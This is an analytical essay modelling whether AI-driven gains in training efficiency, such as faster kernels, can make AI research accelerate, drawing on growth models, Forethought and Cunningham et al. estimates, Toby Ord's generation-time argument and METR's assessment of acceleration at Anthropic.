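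Anthropic argues that a lack of big new ideas may not hold agents back much, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun partly supports this, since shallow and moderate changes produced most of its speedup, but many of those changes used methods that other people had invented. Agents that only recombine published methods would still depend on someone to publish new ones. Claude, for example, needed Contra-Muon, a published method, to beat the human record.

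## Whether a bounded gain can keep research accelerating

Suppose a company makes its training code 1% more efficient and spends the freed compute on experiments. Those experiments lead to a further gain of ε%, which pays for more experiments and another gain of ε × ε%, and so on. As long as ε is below 1, the total is

1 + ε + ε² + ε³ + … = 1 / (1 − ε) percent

With ε at 0.3, feedback raises the original 1% gain to 1.43%, and with ε at 0.9, to 10%. In both cases each round adds less than the last, so the total levels off at a fixed multiple of the original gain. If ε is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the one before and the total grows without limit. If ε is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

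For larger gains, the same sum applies to logarithms. At ε = 0.3, a gain of 2.5 times becomes 2.5 to the power 1.43, or 3.7 times. But if a run starts at 40% utilization and the extra experiments only look for faster kernels, the total can't exceed 2.5 times whatever ε is, and strong feedback only gets the company to that limit sooner. A bounded gain can lead to a total above its own limit only if the freed compute helps people or agents find FLOP gains.

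### A growth model without a ceiling

The series leaves out time. Jones's equation for research puts it back, with the number of experiments in place of research effort:

Ȧ / A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is training efficiency, the left side is its growth rate, E is the number of experiments the company runs per month, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much the pace of progress responds to experiments. If λ is 1, doubling the experiments doubles the pace, and if λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the pace by about 1.41. λ is probably below 1 because parallel experiments partly duplicate each other and somebody still has to think of them. As before, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

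If the company keeps the same chips and every efficiency gain proportionally reduces the compute each experiment needs, then E is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 1.19 times as fast. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10 and the third 8.5. At that pace, infinitely many doublings would take only 6.3 years in total. Training can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before then. With β = 0.75 and the same λ, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so efficiency keeps rising but more and more slowly.

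The two descriptions of the loop agree. If the number of experiments is held at a constant level, setting that level 1% higher eventually makes A λ/β percent higher. So ε is λ/β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

### The same model with a maximum

A simple way to add a maximum M is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/M), which is close to 1 far below the limit and falls to 0 at the limit. Growth is then fastest when

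A / M = (λ − β) / (1 + λ − β)

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the pace of improvement peaks at 20% of the maximum. A program that started at 1% of its maximum would speed up until it reached 20%, where it would be improving 1.7 times as fast as at the start, and then slow down. A run at 40% utilization is already past the peak. For its utilization to grow at an increasing rate, λ − β would have to be greater than 2/3.

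If instead nothing slowed the search until it hit the limit, the pace would rise by 26% as utilization rose from 40% to 100%, then drop to zero. Either way, a 2.5-fold gain is too small to produce much acceleration.

### Capturing 2.5 times at once

Perhaps agents could capture the whole 2.5-fold gain at once instead of gradually. Utilization would then stop improving, but the company would run 2.5 times as many experiments on the same chips from then on. Faster kernels don't use up ideas for better optimizers or architectures, so β doesn't reduce the benefit. With λ = 0.5, researchers would find FLOP gains 2.5^0.5, or 1.58, times as fast.

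If nothing else adds experiments, that pace decays for any positive β. If the new FLOP gains also free compute for experiments, the pace decays only when β is greater than λ. The table follows the second case, with λ = 0.5, β = 1 and FLOP efficiency growing at a rate of 50% a year before the jump.

| Years after the jump | Growth rate without it | Growth rate with it | Lead in FLOP efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
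| 0 | 50% | 79% | 1.0× |
| 1 | 40% | 57% | 1.25× |
| 2 | 33% | 44% | 1.42× |
| 5 | 22% | 27% | 1.75× |
| 10 | 14% | 16% | 2.0× |

After about a year and a half, the company is back to the 50% rate it had before the jump, but its lead keeps growing towards 2.5 times. Multiplied by the 2.5 times from utilization, that makes 6.25, which matches the series for ε = 0.5. So a one-time gain can eventually lead to a much larger total gain, but most of the extra arrives slowly and none of it makes growth accelerate for long.

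The case also assumes a generous efficiency gain. Raising a large run's utilization from 40% to 60% would increase the pace of research by 22%, and a 1.5% gain, like the one Opus 4.8 made on the speedrun, would increase it by about 0.7%.

### When β looks like zero

METR's figures for the speedrun since January 2025 imply a β of about 0. Taken literally, that means progress would accelerate for any positive λ. Even if λ were only 0.1, each doubling of efficiency would make progress 7% faster, until efficiency reached some ceiling.

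The figures cover about one doubling of speed, too little to support that conclusion. If β were 0.2, the work behind each 1% gain would have risen by only 15% over that range, too small a rise to show up in METR's rough estimates of hours. Yet with λ at 0.1, after ten more doublings, progress would be twice as fast as today if β is 0 and half as fast if β is 0.2.

Nobody has measured λ for the contest either. The contestants who said that ideas, rather than compute, held them back were in effect saying that λ was small.

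### Returns to software research as a whole

The published estimates of whether growth would speed up cover much more than kernels and tuning. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) define software as everything that improves AI apart from extra compute, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. They consider a company whose AI systems do all of its research while its stock of chips stays the same. Better software then gives the company more and better AI researchers. Because the compute for experiments stays constant, the feedback in this scenario comes from increased research thinking, whereas in the loop described above it comes through experiments.

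Their central number, r, is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It plays the same part as ε, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60% that progress would at first speed up. They reached the median in steps:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image-recognition models | 1.4 |
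| Count better capabilities as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after pretraining | 4 |
| Remove growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse before full automation | 1.2 |

The starting figure comes from data on how efficiency rose as the number of researchers grew. Much of the rest is judgement, and the two upward steps matter most. Without them, r would be about 0.6 even before the final deduction. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden count only improvements in running efficiency, which is the closest they come to kernels. They get an r of about 1, or between 1 and 2 if they include techniques such as shorter number formats and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Number formats can only be shortened so far, so part of that r can't last.

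Their median estimates imply that each doubling of software makes progress only 3.5% faster. Most of the speedup in their results comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which they put at between 2 and 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8. They estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would.

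As a check on the 1.58, their median values imply an exponent of 0.3 for experimental compute, so 2.5 times as many experiments would make progress 1.32 times as fast. On the other hand, if better software multiplied experiments as well as researchers, r would double to 2.4. That would require every gain to proportionally reduce the compute needed for useful experiments, but Davidson and Houlden think the most important experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run, so they would grow as those runs do.

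### How far away the limits are

Davidson and Houlden also include a ceiling, making r fall by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress begins to slow. If efficiency could rise to only 2.5 times its starting level, that would happen after a gain of 17%.

They estimate the actual headroom at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Part of this is the gap between AI training and human learning. A person's learning up to adulthood takes very roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs, and they suppose that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸. That gap is four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six. They then list ways to improve on human learning. More data than one lifetime provides might give a gain of 10 to 100,000 times, better teaching material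 3 to 300 times, and freedom from the physical constraints on brains 3 to 100 times. The full list adds up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the top of that range to 10, partly because some items may overlap.

Davidson and Houlden admit to a fair amount of guesswork here and call it a massive remaining uncertainty. The largest historical gain they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training GPT-2. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, but it takes the part of that estimate beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden, so it doesn't independently support theirs. It estimates that chip technology could improve by about two more orders of magnitude within the current way of making chips.

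By comparison, a 2.5-fold gain is 0.4 orders of magnitude, and the 40-fold gain in the extreme case of one-bit arithmetic at full utilization is 1.6. Davidson and Houlden measure the distance in FLOPs, so either gain would be in addition to their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. If they are even roughly right, a limit on kernel gains would barely affect how far software can improve. But their estimate gives no reason to expect kernel work to produce the rest of that improvement.

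Faster kernels could help in this scenario by shortening training runs. Each new generation of AI needs training, so as research speeds up, training runs of fixed length would eventually limit the pace of progress. In a variant of the model, every time the pace of progress doubles, the company uses one doubling of software to halve the length of its training runs. This hardly changes the results. A gain of 2.5 times from better utilization is about 1.3 doublings, so it could cover one such halving.

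### An estimate that feedback is still too weak

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same kind of condition from newer data. In its model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Growth accelerates by itself if these three responses multiply to more than 1, and the estimated product is below 1.

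They put the response of algorithms to research effort at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. In past data, the index rose by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). So for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on the index would have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

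Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying that around the loop gives 0.56, so a 1% gain would grow to about 2.3% and stop.

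Both numbers in that comparison could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain were twofold, the return would be about 4% per point. But they list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% return would exceed it. They also think the return per point has been rising. In a note for METR, two of the team call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

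By these numbers, if a company used the whole 2.5-fold gain to train a better model, the index would rise by about 6 points and, at 9% a point, research effort would increase about 1.7 times. That is close to the 1.58 times from using the gain to run more experiments, though the two figures come from different models and both exponents are uncertain.

The paper uses kernels as an example of a "growth spurt", a period in which the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate research, but only temporarily. A kernel at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency, so its contribution has to fall. A spurt can also occur because AI may improve only part of the research process. By Amdahl's law, each further improvement to that part then speeds up the whole process less. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as they are for kernels.

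They also take seriously the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that some algorithms help only at larger scale. In an extreme version they sketch, better algorithms help only as long as the company keeps adding training compute. With a fixed number of chips, even a perfect automated researcher would then reach a limit. A company can get around this by earning more from better models and buying more chips. The paper models that loop too, but it is slower than editing code because it depends on factories and power stations.

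### The time each cycle takes

The equation that reached infinity in 6.3 years did so because it set no minimum time between doublings. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues against this assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He treats progress as a series of steps and calls the time each step takes the generation time. An AI system can't help build its successor's successor until the successor exists.

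If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a particular date. To reach infinity, the steps would have to shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Steps of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on shorten fast enough, since they add up to 4 years, but steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit.

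Ord's cycles take decades for a new way of printing chips, months for better pretraining, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. He expects the very short ones to run out quickly if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Kernel tuning is one of these short cycles, and the agents that stopped improving after a few rounds fit that expectation.

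But faster kernels can also shorten the long cycles. Suppose a new generation takes six months, three of them for training, and each generation is 1.5 times as good as the last. Capability then grows 2.25-fold a year. If engineers make the training 2.5 times as fast, the cycle takes 4.2 months and capability grows 3.2-fold a year. This large increase lasts as long as each generation brings the same improvement. But growth is still exponential, only at a higher rate, and the three months of other work now take up most of the cycle.

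Ord's argument covers chips, architectures and intelligence itself as well as efficiency, but one of his conclusions applies directly to the speedrun's β. He concludes that whether growth explodes depends on how the returns behave over the whole range, so a measurement over a short stretch can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless the shape of the curve is already known. He still counts a measured acceleration as some evidence for one. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he also writes that AI research could become dangerously fast without one, because a steady tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress every year.

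### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was direct evidence from inside one company, Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic considers the threshold met when capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause.

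In July 2026, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross this threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5. That estimate indicated faster progress but didn't establish a doubling. A later card, for a Haiku model, listed a speedup of about 1.7 times.

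The newest figure is higher and comes from outside the company. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores included unreleased models, and Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone don't show a clear change of pace. METR's researchers believe that AI caused most of the acceleration and are confident that faster growth in training compute did not.

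Anthropic told investors in early November that it may be about to meet its own threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks, based on reading it, that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports several caveats from METR. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better. The first caveat matters most here because agents also do their best optimization work on tasks that can be clearly graded.

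METR also asked staff how much AI helped them, and those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR has doubts about such answers. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from these surveys. Taken at face value, though, the 12 times is hard to reconcile with a pace of 1.9 times, which is roughly its fourth root. Some of the gap must come from timing, because the 12 describes the newest model and the 1.9 covers a whole year. The rest may mean that staff overestimate their gains, or that their extra output has to wait for another step in the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that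 human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

METR nonetheless saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, and no strong diminishing returns. This is a more direct assessment of the loop than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, and it suggests the opposite. But readers can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He wrote that explaining what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much, and he promised a report with Anthropic's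 own analysis in the following weeks.

Because of the redactions, it is unclear how much of the 1.9 comes from kernels and tuning. If METR counted training compute in operations performed, higher utilization would have counted as growth in compute, so METR's finding on compute would limit how much of the acceleration better kernels in the main training runs could explain. Faster experiments could still have contributed.

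One year of data is also too short to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a one-time gain. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a company that raised its training efficiency by a factor of 2.5 in one year would gain about 6 index points that year, more than a third of the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Its scores would seem to accelerate and then return to their earlier rate. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had warned that such extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.
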